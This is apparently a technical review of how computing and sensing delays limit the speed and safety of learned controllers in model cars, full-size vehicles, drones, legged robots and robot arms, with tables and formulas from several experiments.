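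Accuracy on recorded data was a poor guide to driving performance. When the one-image network trained on fast laps was tested at slow speed, its average steering error on recordings rose only from 0.024 to 0.027, on a scale where full lock is 1, but its collisions rose from 2 to 16. The effect of speed matters for tests of full-size cars, which often drive slowly for safety. In an earlier project, the Tartu group had run a real car at 0.5 to 0.8 times the speed of the human driver. A network that fails such a test might have driven well at its training speed.

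### How computing time limits speed

For the delay experiment, a skilled driver recorded training laps averaging 8.3 s, or 2.0 m/s. The network needed 24 ms to compute each command, and the researchers added waits of 25, 50, 75 or 100 ms. At each setting, they raised the speed until the car crashed regularly, slowed it slightly, and drove about 25 laps. They counted the network as keeping its training speed if its laps averaged 9.15 s or less.

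The network could still drive at the speed it was trained at with 24 or 49 ms of computing time, but not with 74 ms. At 2.0 m/s, the car travels 5 cm in 24 ms, 10 cm in 49 ms and 15 cm, about a fifth of the track's width, in 74 ms. Tampuu and colleagues note that such a delay is realistic, since ordinary image preprocessing or an image with four times as many pixels would push their car's computing time above 74 ms.

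The master's thesis behind the experiment, *Effect of Delays/Lag and Fighting it in Self-driving Neural Networks* (Uduste, 2022), reports that the camera took an image every 50 ms and that the car skipped images only when computing took longer than that. Increasing the computing time from 24 to 49 ms therefore added delay but hardly changed the control period, and the fastest lap slowed only from 8.5 to 8.6 s. At the next step, the control period also grew, and the fastest lap slowed to 10.1 s.

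Slowing down compensated for longer delays, but the speed did not have to fall in proportion to the computing time. Uduste measured computing times of 78, 105 and 131 ms at the three longest settings. At the highest speeds the network could manage, the car travelled 13, 16 and 18 cm during those times. In theory, a loop with fixed steering gains has a constant critical delay distance, but only if the delay includes the whole loop. The computing time excludes delays from the camera, the servo and the wait for the next image. If these added about 150 ms, the car would have travelled 38 to 39 cm during the total delay at every setting from 49 ms upwards. The 150 ms was chosen to fit the results and has not been measured on this car.

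### Label shifting

Label shifting pairs each training image with a driver's command from slightly later, ideally from when the computation will end, instead of the command given when the image was taken. It changes only the training data and needs no extra computing on the car.

The recordings had 20 images per second, so Tampuu and colleagues could shift the commands in steps of 50 ms. They trained one network for each shift, including two with earlier commands, which delay the steering further. The table gives the average lap time in seconds at the highest speed each network could manage, with one column for each computing time. A dash means the network could not drive a clean lap at any speed.

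| Shift of the commands | 24 ms | 49 ms | 74 ms | 99 ms | 124 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms earlier | 10.3 | 11.9 | 13.2 | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| 50 ms earlier | 9.3 | 9.7 | 11.8 | 13.8 | 13.7 |
| None | 8.5 | 8.6 | 10.1 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| 50 ms later | 7.4 | 7.8 | 9.1 | 10.5 | 11.3 |
| 100 ms later | – | 8.0 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 10.6 |
| 150 ms later | – | – | – | 8.1 | 9.1 |
| 200 ms later | – | – | – | – | – |

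A shift of 50 ms made the car faster at every delay. With a shift of 150 ms, it kept its training speed even at 124 ms of computing time. The fastest lap time, 7.4 s, beat every lap in the training data and came from a network that issued its commands about 26 ms earlier than the human driver would have. Too large a shift made the car turn into the inside wall.

Tampuu and colleagues describe these as the highest safe speeds, but Uduste also counted the laps on which the car touched a wall or needed rescuing, and at some settings most laps were like this. At a delay of 99 ms, the network with a 150 ms label shift drove 8.1 s laps, but only about 5 of 25 were clean. The unshifted network took 11.5 s and drove about 8 clean laps. At 74 ms, the 100 ms shift cut the lap time from 10.1 to 8.5 s but also cut the clean laps from 18 to 10. Label shifting clearly helped at 49 ms, where a 50 ms shift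 made the laps faster and raised the number of clean ones from 19 to 24. At the longer delays, part of the speed gain may come only from accepting more crashes.

Tampuu and colleagues name as a limitation that their experiment does not separate the effect of late commands from that of infrequent ones, but the same data can help separate them. Subtracting the shift from the measured computing time gives how late each command was compared with the human driver's. Several combinations of shift and computing time have nearly the same lateness but very different computing times, so they differ in how often the car received a new command.

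| Measured computing time | 19 to 26 ms early | 74 to 81 ms late | 124 to 131 ms late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 ms | 7.4 s | 9.3 s | 10.3 s |
| 78 ms | 8.5 s | 10.1 s | 11.8 s |
| 131 ms | 9.1 s | 11.3 s | 12.5 s |

Lap times rise from left to right, so late commands slow the car even when it receives as many of them. Lap times also rise from top to bottom, so longer computing slows the car even when the commands are timed correctly. With 131 ms of computing, the car received fewer than 8 commands per second instead of 20, and each was based on an older image; label shifting fixes neither problem.

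Label shifting also can't give the network information about anything that happens after the image. Uduste saw that the networks with shifts of 150 and 200 ms failed to make small corrections. If the car began to drift towards a wall, it kept drifting until it hit the wall. This is probably because the human driver often corrected a small drift within 150 ms, so the later command that the network learned for that image was already "straight on". Label shifting can restore the timing of a turn that is visible in advance, but a large shift may weaken the feedback that keeps the car on its path.

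### Delay in recent small-car experiments

Some small racing cars now compute their commands very quickly. *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports an average inference time of 3.5 ms, including preprocessing and publishing the command, for a car steered by laser scanner. The planner and controller in *Trajectory Planning and Control near the Limits* (2026) run 150 times a second, and the car holds its last command when a cycle occasionally overruns.

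Other parts of the loop remain slow. *LACART* (2026) describes a 1:43 scale car that a computer steers using an overhead camera. The control period was 40 ms, but the estimate of the car's position arrived 62 ms late on average. The car sometimes hit the edge of the track when obstacles were awkwardly placed, which the paper attributes to steering limits and delays. *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2025) reports lowering the top speed from 2 m/s in simulation to 1.5 m/s on the physical car because network latency delayed the steering. At top speed, the car then travels a quarter less distance during the same delay.

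Couto and colleagues' physical car drove for about 12 minutes over twelve sessions without a collision. Its usual delay of 60 ms did no harm at 0.15 m/s. Occasional gaps between images were riskier, the longest lasting 1.04 s. The car would have travelled 16 cm in that time, but a cut-off stopped the motor after 500 ms and let the car coast.

None of these experiments varied the delay on the physical car. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) calls for measurements of how performance changes with delay, and for full latency distributions instead of averages. It also suggests that racing cars fail suddenly beyond a certain latency, but its graph of this is a conceptual sketch without data.

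In *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles*, Ding and Eskandarian (2026) varied the delay while a person steered a 1:10 scale car over a 4G mobile network. Commands took about 100 ms to reach the car, and information from the car took about 300 ms to return. The researchers then raised the command delay to 300, 400 and 500 ms. After each lane change, they stopped the car and measured the gap between its left wheels and the lane line, averaged over three trials. The table gives the indoor results without driver assistance, sorted by delay distance and assuming the return delay stayed at 300 ms.

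| Speed (m/s) | Round-trip delay (ms) | Delay distance (m) | Gap to the line (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 400 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| 0.65 | 600 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 0.65 | 700 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 1.2 | 400 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| 0.65 | 800 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 1.2 | 600 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| 1.2 | 700 | 0.84 | −0.07 |
| 1.2 | 800 | 0.96 | −0.15 |

A negative gap means the wheels crossed the line. The paper's table lists the −0.15 m result as indoor, but its text places it on a banked road outdoors. The gap depends closely on the delay distance. Driving at 0.65 m/s with 800 ms of delay gave almost the same result as driving at 1.2 m/s with 400 ms. When an on-board assistance system corrected the steering, the indoor gap never fell below 0.22 m.

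### From model cars to full size

The link between speed and delay should also hold for full-size vehicles, because it follows from the geometry of steering. The thresholds in milliseconds do not transfer directly, and their full-size equivalents depend on how one scales the speed. In their replies to the reviewers of *The Effects of Speed and Delays on Test-Time Performance*, the Tartu researchers multiply both lengths and speeds by ten, so 0.7 m/s on the model corresponds to 25 km/h. Times then stay the same, and the 78 ms delay at which the network could no longer drive at its training speed would apply to a full-size car at 73 km/h.

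No ordinary car could drive that course at that speed. The model's tightest turn has a radius of about 0.7 m, and taking it at 2 m/s requires a sideways acceleration of about 6 m/s², roughly the limit for many road tyres. Multiplying lengths and speeds by ten raises the acceleration to about 60 m/s², six times gravity. To keep the acceleration the same, speed should increase only by the square root of ten, about 3.2, which increases times by the same factor. The equivalent full-size car would drive at 23 km/h and could no longer maintain its training speed once the delay reached about 250 ms. In both conversions the car travels 1.6 m during the delay, so distance is a better basis for comparison than time.

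The track is also wide for the cars. Scaled up ten times, it would be 6 to 8 m across, about two normal lanes, so a full-size car in a single lane would have less room for the same error.

Steering hardware is another difference. *Safety-Aware Bayesian Inference of Personalized Lane Keeping Controllers with Hardware-in-the-Loop Validation* (2026) measured about 130 ms between command and wheel response on a test rig with a physical steering wheel, and cites about 200 ms for an automated vehicle with production steering. In 200 ms, a car travels 1.3 m at 23 km/h and 6 m at 108 km/h. Such slow steering leaves less time for computing within the total delay that can be tolerated.

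The Tartu network also drove on the track where it was trained, under similar lighting. When Uduste cropped out the upper part of the images, which showed the room beyond the track, the car repeatedly drove into walls. The network may therefore have used features of the room to decide when to turn. On an unfamiliar road, it would lack those cues and might tolerate a different delay.

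## Trials on full-size vehicles

Researchers rarely add delay to a full-size car, because a car that weaves out of its lane can hurt someone. Khalil and Kwon installed their delay software on a full-size research car but ran all 180 delay tests in simulation for safety and repeatability. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark that recreates real intersections in simulation, gives another reason to test in simulation: traffic differs on every drive, and staging it could endanger other road users.

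Huang and colleagues ran the most detailed road test, using their electric van at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. They tested TRIAGE, a procedure for choosing a published driving network for a given vehicle. TRIAGE rejects any network whose plans arrive too late, however high its benchmark score.

### The van and its deadline

The van has an NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics processor and a precise satellite and inertial navigation system. Its factory front camera has a field of view of 24.7°, but the networks need at least 64°, so the team added three wide-angle cameras. The trials took place on quiet business-park and residential roads with speed limits of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less, and a safety driver was ready to take over.

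The van's controller acts every 10 ms, and none of the camera-based networks can plan that fast, so the controller tracks the latest plan. Before measuring any latencies, the team set a deadline of 1.2 s for each plan. A network passes if the 95th percentile of its end-to-end latency meets this deadline, so up to one plan in twenty can be late. The team measured end-to-end latency from the newest camera image used in a plan to the finished plan.

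Five networks then drove a 143 m route with the speed limited to 4 m/s. The route was straight for about the first 65 m and then turned right. A trip counted as completed if the safety driver did not have to take over. The team measured the onboard times in the table while the van was parked with its sensors and recording running.

| Network | Benchmark score | Inference, laboratory (s) | Inference, on board (s) | End-to-end, median (s) | End-to-end, 95th percentile (s) | Trips completed |
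|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVA | 91.2 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.52 | 1.580 | 0 of 5 |
| ReCogDrive | 90.4 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 1.15 | 1.204 | 0 of 5 |
| DriveVLA-W0 | 90.3 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 1.007 | 4 of 5 |
| LTF | 84.1 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.772 | 5 of 5 |
| Latent-WAM | – | – | 0.11 | 0.82 | 0.884 | 5 of 5 |

The benchmark, NAVSIM, uses recorded driving to score plans from 0 to 100. The two networks with the highest scores missed the deadline and completed no trips. TRIAGE selected DriveVLA-W0, the highest-scoring network that met the deadline. It passed the team's acceptance test, which required four completed trips out of five, and left its lane once, in the turn.

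### How far inference time understates latency

All four networks with a laboratory inference time would have met the deadline if inference were the only delay. The gap between inference time and end-to-end latency is largest for LTF. Its median inference time on an idle workstation was 69 ms per call. When a person drove the van while LTF planned in the background, the 95th percentile of its end-to-end latency was 0.81 s, nearly twelve times as long. Comparing a median with a 95th percentile exaggerates the difference slightly, but even the median was 0.72 s with the van parked. LTF spent most of that time waiting for an image from a side camera.

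Inference itself was slower on the van for some networks. WAM-Flow took 0.78 s per plan in the laboratory and 1.21 s on the parked van with the display tools closed, just over the deadline. Alpamayo-1.5, which has ten billion parameters, slowed from 0.96 s to 2.01 s. With the display tools open, their median times rose to 2.66 s and 4.53 s. The team excluded both networks.

Measuring delay from the newest image also understates how old the input is for networks that use several past images. DriveVLA-W0 uses two, and the older one was up to 2.01 s old at the 95th percentile when the plan was ready. For DriveVA, the oldest image was 3.58 s old.

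### Did latency cause the failures?

The deadline separated the networks that failed from those that passed, but this is weak evidence that latency caused the failures. Even if latency had no effect, a rule that rejects two of five networks would have a one in ten chance of rejecting the two that failed. ReCogDrive missed the deadline by only 4 ms, and Huang and colleagues agree that this is too little to explain its five failures.

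LTF also failed for reasons unrelated to latency. With its two side views blacked out, it left its lane in both trips. After further training on local recordings, it predicted the human driver's path more accurately but drifted out of its lane in both trips. In all four trips, the median age of the observation behind the current plan was still about 0.8 s.

### Adding delay to one network

The team then tested the effect of delay directly by holding back LTF's finished plans. They drove LTF's trips in random order, and the safety driver did not know which setting was in use. The last column gives the 95th percentile of the steering wheel's turning speed.

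| Added delay (s) | Median observation age (s) | Trips completed | Steering-wheel speed (degrees per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 5 of 5 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 1.59 | 3 of 3 | 27 |
| 1.0 | 2.34 | 3 of 3 | 40 |
| 2.0 | 3.88 | 0 of 2 | 80 |

With 1.0 s of added delay, the steering moved in steps and felt jerky to the safety driver. With 2.0 s, the steering wheel swung more and more widely, up to 220°, and the van left its lane after 116 m on one trip and 59 m on the other. If delay had no effect, the chance that the two failures among these 13 trips would both occur at the longest delay would be 1 in 78. Huang and colleagues conclude that their 1.2 s deadline is conservative for this route and speed.

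The results also suggest that latency alone did not stop DriveVA. LTF completed all three trips at a median observation age of 2.34 s, slightly more than the 2.26 s measured for DriveVA in an earlier test on the same van. DriveVA's plans may have been worse on this van for other reasons, or its reliance on older images may have made the delay more harmful.

The observation age rose by more than the added delay because plans also became less frequent. LTF normally produced a plan every 0.09 s, but with 1.0 s of added delay it produced one every 1.09 s. The formula for average age, latency plus half the period, gives 2.3 s for that setting, close to the measured 2.34 s. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of older plans from that of less frequent ones.

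The failure at 2.0 s of added delay probably has a more specific cause, which is that plans ran out before new ones arrived. Each plan lasts until 4 s after its image was taken, and the controller then holds the last command. At that delay, the age of the observation should rise from about 2.8 s to 4.8 s before the next plan arrives, so the controller should have been holding a command about 40% of the time. The team measured 44%. By the same arithmetic, plans start to run out at about 1.6 s of added delay. A network with longer plans might tolerate more delay.

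### Held commands and tracked plans on the road

In a separate experiment, the team compared plan tracking with command hold on a 1.66 km loop with six turns, at up to 1.5 m/s. DriveVA supplied the plans for both. Under command hold, the controller computed speed and curvature only once per plan. Each controller drove two separate runs, so the plans were made from different images, although their typical age and frequency were the same.

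| | Plan tracking | Command hold |
|---|---|---|
| Time under control | 6.1 min | 7.4 min |
| Distance | 511 m | 595 m |
| Takeovers | 3 | 4 |
| Due to an error in the plan | 2 | 2 |
| Due to an outdated command | 0 | 1 |
| Due to outside causes | 1 | 1 |

A rater who did not know which controller was in use judged the cause of each takeover. The rater attributed only one to an outdated command. It occurred under command hold, as theory suggests, but one event is too few to show a difference. The takeover rates were similar, at 5.9 per kilometre for plan tracking and 6.7 for command hold. At 1.5 m/s, the van travels only 3.4 m in 2.26 s, so outdated commands could do little harm. The comparison would be more informative at a higher speed with a network that makes fewer planning errors.

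### What fine-tuning can and cannot recover

Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning cannot remove all the loss caused by acting on old observations. They define the risk of a system as its average loss from events such as collisions and tracking errors. For a fixed latency, they prove that

risk of the fine-tuned network with delay ≥ lowest possible risk with delay ≥ lowest possible risk without delay

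The first inequality holds because fine-tuning changes only the network's weights. The network still acts on observations of the same age, so its risk cannot be lower than that of the best possible network under that delay. The second holds because a network with fresh observations could always use only the older ones. Fresh observations therefore never raise the lowest possible risk, and they strictly lower it if the best action depends on something that happens during the delay, such as a cyclist swerving.

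The proof assumes that the latency, the sensors, the network's inputs and the way the controller uses its outputs all stay the same. Fine-tuning could still help with anything predictable. For example, if a vehicle drifts sideways at a known constant speed, a network can learn to allow for the drift and remove the delay's effect completely. Label shifting on the Tartu model car works in a similar way. The proof also doesn't establish how large the unavoidable loss is, and it could be close to zero on an empty road.

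Part of the claim depends on what counts as fine-tuning. A network can compensate for the delay better if it also receives issued commands that have not yet taken effect. Huang and colleagues consider this a change to the system's design because the network needs a new input.

Fine-tuning did not make the networks faster either. It changed the inference time of TransFuser, a network similar to LTF, by 0.18%. ReCogDrive became 13.3% slower because fine-tuning added small extra layers to it.

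For plan tracking, they derive an upper limit on the harm:

extra risk from delay ≤ *K* × average change in the plan during the delay

The change in the plan is measured as the largest shift of any of its points. The limit requires the tracking controller to be contracting, meaning that two vehicles starting from slightly different positions would converge on the same path. The loss must also change gradually, so that a small change in the path cannot make it jump. A collision would cause such a jump, so the loss has to be defined in a way that smooths it out.

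The constant *K* depends on both properties, and Huang and colleagues do not calculate it for the van. The limit therefore explains why a stable plan can tolerate delay, but it does not predict the error in metres or the number of collisions that a given delay causes. It also stops applying when a plan runs out and the controller holds its last command, as happened with 2.0 s of added delay.

### Missed deadlines in simulation

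The team had also tested deadlines in the CARLA simulator, using routes from Bench2Drive. SimLingo, one of the best networks on that benchmark, takes about 0.6 s to produce each plan. In one town, it completed every route without a collision with no deadline. With a 0.5 s deadline, it covered 48% of the route length and collided in 80% of runs. The figures were the same in a second town. In a third town, in fog, it covered 58% and collided in 90% of runs. Each percentage comes from only 10 or 15 runs.

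ORION, a slower network, takes 1.02 s per plan and missed every deadline. It had no collisions because it never left the start. TCP, which takes 63 ms, completed as much of its routes as before.

These collision rates do not measure the effect of a 0.6 s delay. The simulation discarded any command that missed the deadline and repeated the last one that had been on time. SimLingo thus drove mostly on commands from the occasional fast calculation, and these commands could be much older than 0.6 s. In a real car, a late command would still take effect.

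In another simulated test, the camera images froze at random for up to 1 or 3 s, while the networks kept planning with fresh measurements of speed and position. SimLingo still had no collisions, and the other three networks' collision rates rose by at most 13 percentage points. Huang and colleagues conclude that driving tolerates old images but not old commands. However, the comparison is uneven because SimLingo missed the command deadline most of the time, whereas each camera was frozen only about 10% of the time in the milder test and 24% in the harsher one, judging by the frequency and length of the freezes.

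The team also tried to convert a network to plan tracking by passing its delayed plans to the existing controller. None of the three versions worked. The best completed 7% of the route length and collided on every route. The controller treated each plan as starting at the car's current position, but the car had already passed the plan's first points, so the path folded back on itself.

### Other tests with full-size cars

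Pan, Xu and colleagues at Tsinghua University added delay to the steering loop of a ChangAn SUV (*Cloud Control of Connected Vehicle under Bi-directional Time-varying delay*, 2023). The car changed lanes at 3.5 m/s, steering by an inertial position sensor instead of a camera. The car's own delay was 0.15 to 0.35 s, and they added another 0.35 to 0.40 s, for a total of 0.50 to 0.75 s.

The car followed the path accurately with only its own delay. With the added delay, an ordinary feedback controller became unstable in some runs. A controller that used the same steering gains but also predicted the car's motion followed the path every time. The team reports ten tests but does not say how many became unstable.

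Their result agrees well with the kinematic bicycle model. Putting their published gains into the formula for the critical delay gives 0.54 to 0.61 s, depending on which point on the car is taken as its position. The car's own delay is well below this range. With the added delay, the total varies from just below the range to well above it, so the formula predicts that some runs would be unstable.

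The trials with delay on the electric van and the SUV involved very little driving. The van made eight trips, covering about 1 km in total, and neither vehicle exceeded 4 m/s. Beregi and colleagues tested a car at 15 m/s, but they varied the steering gains and kept the delay at about 0.8 s. For each pair of gains, they kept only the most stable of three runs, assuming that measurement noise had made the others look worse. Their chart may therefore be slightly optimistic near the stability boundary.

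Werner and colleagues studied a car's own delay by compensating for it. Their Mercedes-AMG drifted around a circle of 10 m radius, with its rear tyres sliding. The steering and the engine responded with different delays, and the car's sideways angle swung further and further. When the controller used a prediction of the car's future state, the growing swings disappeared, both in simulation and on the real car.

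People can adapt to added delay, at least briefly. *The Effects of Visual and Control Latency on Piloting a Quadcopter* (2018) describes an experiment by Blissing and colleagues in which people drove real cars through a slalom while wearing headsets that showed delayed video of the road. At three levels of delay, the drivers compensated by changing how they drove.

### Delays of several seconds

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested much longer delays by having four general-purpose AI models drive a Toyota Corolla around a 127 m course of cones. Each model used camera images to choose a steering angle, a speed and a duration of 5 to 60 s. The car carried out each command while the model worked on the next one, and braked if the command ended before the next one was ready.

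The median time from a model's previous action to its next driving command ranged from 4.9 s for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to 22.2 s for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The car typically travelled about 4 m between the last image the model had received and the start of its next command. In 11 attempts, only GPT-6 Astra finished the course, on its second try. On its first try, GPT-6 Astra commanded speeds of 0.7 to 1.5 m/s, and the car ran wide halfway round. On its second, it commanded speeds of 0.5 to 0.8 m/s and checked the cameras 33 times instead of 13.

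Slowing down reduces the delay distance, but the successful attempt also benefited from what the model had learned about the course. Eight attempts ended at the first turn, mainly because the models misjudged which side of a line of cones the lane was on, according to Ramabadran and colleagues. Latency was not the main problem in most of the failures.

Letting the car stop while it waited for the next command did not solve the problem either. Claude Fable 5.1 never issued a new command before the previous one expired, so the car stopped repeatedly. The Corolla's power steering turns the wheels only once the car is rolling. It took a median of 4.0 s to complete 90% of a steering change from a standstill, compared with 1.9 s on the move, so each stop added about 2 s of steering delay to the next command.

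## Drones, ground robots and robot arms

Robots that fly, walk or handle objects have the same sources of delay as cars, but a late command affects each differently. For a drone or a delivery robot, the main danger is often detecting a single obstacle too late.

### Braking for an obstacle

The stopping-distance formula for cars also applies to robots. Braking from a speed *v* with a deceleration *a* takes *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, so a robot with latency *L* just stops in time for an obstacle detected at a distance *d* if

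*d* = *v*² / (2*a*) + *v* · *L*

Solving this quadratic equation for *v* gives the highest safe speed:

*v*max = √(*a*²*L*² + 2*ad*) − *aL*

With no latency, a robot that detects obstacles *d* = 10 m away and brakes at *a* = 5 m/s² can safely travel at up to 10 m/s. A latency of 50 ms lowers this limit to 9.75 m/s, and 500 ms lowers it to 7.8 m/s, so a tenfold increase in latency reduces the safe speed by only a fifth. A short latency *L* lowers the safe speed by about *aL*. When the latency is much longer than the braking time, the safe speed approaches *d*/*L*, and at 5 s the limit is 1.9 m/s. If an obstacle can appear at any moment, *L* must also include the wait for the next observation.

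Besides slowing down, the robot can make up for the delay by detecting obstacles from further away.

### Swerving around an obstacle

A drone in a hurry may prefer to swerve. Falanga, Kim and Scaramuzza (2019), in *How Fast Is Too Fast?*, analysed a robot that keeps its forward speed and avoids stationary obstacles by moving sideways, with a limit on its acceleration. To move sideways by a distance *r* and come to rest there, it accelerates over the first half of the distance and brakes over the second. Each half takes √(*r*/*a*), so the manoeuvre takes 2√(*r*/*a*). The robot reaches the obstacle after *d*/*v*, and the latency and the manoeuvre must both fit into that time:

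*v*max = *d* / (*L* + 2√(*r*/*a*))

If latency is small, doubling the detection distance doubles the safe speed for swerving but raises the safe speed for braking by only about 41%.

Falanga and colleagues used their analysis to compare ordinary cameras with an event camera, in which each pixel reports a change in brightness within microseconds rather than at the next frame. *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (Mandaokar and Rinner, 2026) restates the formula and applies it to the three sensors, for a detection distance of 2 m and a sideways distance of 0.8 m. The table gives the paper's results for an acceleration of 10 m/s², and the last column applies the same formula to 200 m/s².

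| Sensor | Latency (ms) | Highest speed at 10 m/s² (m/s) | Highest speed at 200 m/s² (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One camera | 26 | 3.38 | 13.1 |
| Stereo camera | 17 | 3.43 | 13.9 |
| Event camera | 7 | 3.49 | 15.0 |

At an acceleration of 10 m/s², the manoeuvre takes 0.57 s, and cutting latency by 19 ms raises the speed by 3%. At 200 m/s², it takes 0.13 s, and the same cut raises the speed by 14%. Drone Below's *Event Cameras Help Autonomous Drones Duck and Dive* (2019) reports a similar figure from the original study, about 12% for a drone with a thrust of 20 times its weight. The most powerful drones of the time had a thrust of about 10 times their weight.

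In flight tests, the researchers threw a football at a drone with an event camera. A thrown ball can stand in for fast flight towards an obstacle because only the relative speed matters. TechEBlog's *Drone Obstacle Avoidance* quotes the researchers as saying that motion-capture data showed the ball would have hit the drone each time if the drone had not moved. In later flights by the same group, described by Robohub, the system detected objects in 3.5 ms and the drone avoided more than 90% of them. One was a ball thrown from 3 m away at 10 m/s, which gave the drone 0.3 s to get clear. These flights show that a drone with a fast sensor can dodge obstacles, but they don't measure how much worse it would do with a slower sensor.

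### Later work on drones

A quadrotor has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) therefore includes the time for this rotation in its calculation of the speed limit, which makes the sensor's share of the total time even smaller.

Mandaokar and Rinner extended the analysis to moving obstacles. They also require the drone to be fully clear before the obstacle comes within the distance *r*, whereas the earlier formula completes the manoeuvre only as the drone passes the obstacle. Their limit on the drone's own speed is

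(*d* − *r*) / (*L* + √(2*r*/*a*)) − speed of the obstacle

The square root is the time needed to move sideways by *r* without braking. For a stationary obstacle detected at 2 m, with an acceleration of 10 m/s² and a latency of 15 ms, this formula gives 2.9 m/s, compared with 3.4 m/s from the earlier one.

Mandaokar and Rinner's own drone detects obstacles by radar. A Raspberry Pi processes each radar frame in 14 ms, but the software usually waits for several frames before it decides to dodge, adding a median of 61 ms. The drone therefore takes 75 ms from first detection to issue the avoidance command, and the manoeuvre takes another 0.33 s. Mandaokar and Rinner conclude that sensing latency is not the limiting factor. By their figures, each extra metre of detection distance lets the drone avoid obstacles at a closing speed 2.5 m/s higher. At a detection distance of 8 m, eliminating the 14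 ms of processing would help only as much as detecting obstacles about 25 cm further away.

The drone avoided the ball in all 20 tethered indoor flights and in all 39 outdoor manoeuvres, at closing speeds of up to 14.6 m/s. With only 59 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%. The software aimed to start dodging 1.5 s before the predicted collision, far earlier than necessary, so the flights do not show how much more delay the drone could have tolerated.

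### A walking robot with a slow model

Some robots follow instructions in everyday language, such as "go to the vending machine at the end of the corridor". They use a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models can take seconds to interpret a scene, while the people around the robot keep walking.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TIC-VLA*, divide the work between two networks, as *SWIFT* and *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* do for cars. A vision-language model with about one billion parameters interprets the scene and the instruction, and a small action policy chooses the robot's movements ten times a second without waiting for it. At each step, the action policy receives:

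- the current camera image and the robot's current speed and turning rate
- the internal state of the vision-language model from its latest finished run
- the age of the images behind that run
- how far the robot has moved and turned since those images

For example, the inputs might indicate that the guidance comes from images 3 s old and that the robot has since moved 2 m forward and turned 20° left. The policy can then learn to reinterpret the old guidance from the robot's current position. Predictors for steering make a similar correction with an explicit model of the car.

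The action policy first learned from human demonstrations paired with guidance 0 to 10 s old. It then trained by trial and error in a simulator, where the guidance arrived about 5 s late on average. The tests used 85 simulated tasks in a hospital, an office, a warehouse and a street, with up to 200 pedestrians. Most tasks counted as a success if the robot stopped within 1.5 m of its goal before time ran out.

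| Version | Success rate | Tasks with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Robot stops while the slow model runs | 33% | 41% |
| Two networks, without information about delay | 31% | 40% |
| Two networks, with information about delay | 47% | 34% |
| The same, after practice in the simulator | 55% | 28% |

The vision-language model finished a run about every 2 s in these tests. Giving the policy information about the delay and training it on old guidance raised successes from 26 to 40 of 85, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Leaving out only the robot's own movement lowered successes to 35, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The version that stops during each model run always has fresh guidance, but it moves for only 0.5 s between runs, so it probably ran out of time on some tasks.

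Huang, Zhang and colleagues also varied the age of the guidance from 1 to 5 s. The policy trained only on demonstrations succeeded noticeably less often as the delay grew. The policy that had also practised in the simulator did better at every delay. Collision rates hardly changed with delay for either policy, probably because both used the current image to avoid people. The experiment therefore does not show that a robot can walk safely among people when all its information is 5 s old.

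Reducing the delay can hurt performance if it makes the guidance worse. When the vision-language model skipped its written reasoning, it ran four times a second instead of once every two seconds, but the success rate fell from 55% to 40%.

The team then tested a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot in a corridor, an office, a plaza and an outdoor walkway, with five attempts in each. An attempt failed if a person had to intervene to prevent a collision.

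| System | Computer | Time per action plan (s) | Time per run of the slow model (s) | Successes (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIC-VLA | Laptop | 0.09 | 3.4 | 17 |
| TIC-VLA | Small onboard computer | 0.12 | 4.8 | 15 |
| TIC-VLA | Remote workstation | 0.03 | 1.7 | 16 |
| DualVLN | Remote workstation | 0.30 | 1.5 | 10 |
| NaVILA | Remote workstation | 4.1 (whole model) | – | 7 |

TIC-VLA's results on the three computers are too close to rank. Huang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that communication with the remote workstation cancelled out its faster computing, but a difference of one success is too small to need explaining. DualVLN also has a fast and a slow part, and it succeeded less often than TIC-VLA even though its slow part ran faster than any other in the comparison. The two systems differ in network and training as well as in how they handle delay, so the comparison can't isolate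 the benefit of informing the policy of the delay.

### Robot arms and action chunks

Vision-language-action models for robot arms usually predict several future movements at once, in a sequence called an action chunk. The model π0.5, for example, predicts 50 actions at 20 ms intervals, which cover one second of motion. Many systems execute the first half of a chunk, stop the arm while the model computes the next one, and then continue. These pauses slow the work and may be absent from the model's training data.

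Computing the next chunk while the arm is still moving removes the pauses, but the new chunk may conflict with the old one. For example, the old chunk may take the hand over an obstacle, while the new one takes it underneath. If the robot switches between them halfway, the arm jerks. If it averages them, the hand may hit the obstacle.

Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, solve this by making the new chunk continue the old one. Their method, real-time chunking, treats the overlap like a damaged picture in which some parts are known and the software has to fill in the rest. One cycle works as follows:

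1. While the arm executes the current chunk, the software takes the latest observation and begins to compute the next chunk in the background.
2. It estimates how many actions the arm will execute before the computation ends, using the longest of the recent delays.
3. It freezes that number of actions at the start of the new chunk to the values in the old one, since the arm will carry them out anyway.
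4. It pulls the remaining overlapping actions towards the old chunk, with a weight that shrinks the further ahead they lie. Actions beyond the end of the old chunk are free.
5. The model starts from random numbers and refines them into a chunk over several steps. At each step, the software estimates the finished chunk, compares it with the old one using these weights, and corrects the result to reduce the difference.
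6. When the new chunk is ready, the arm switches to it, skipping the actions whose time has passed.

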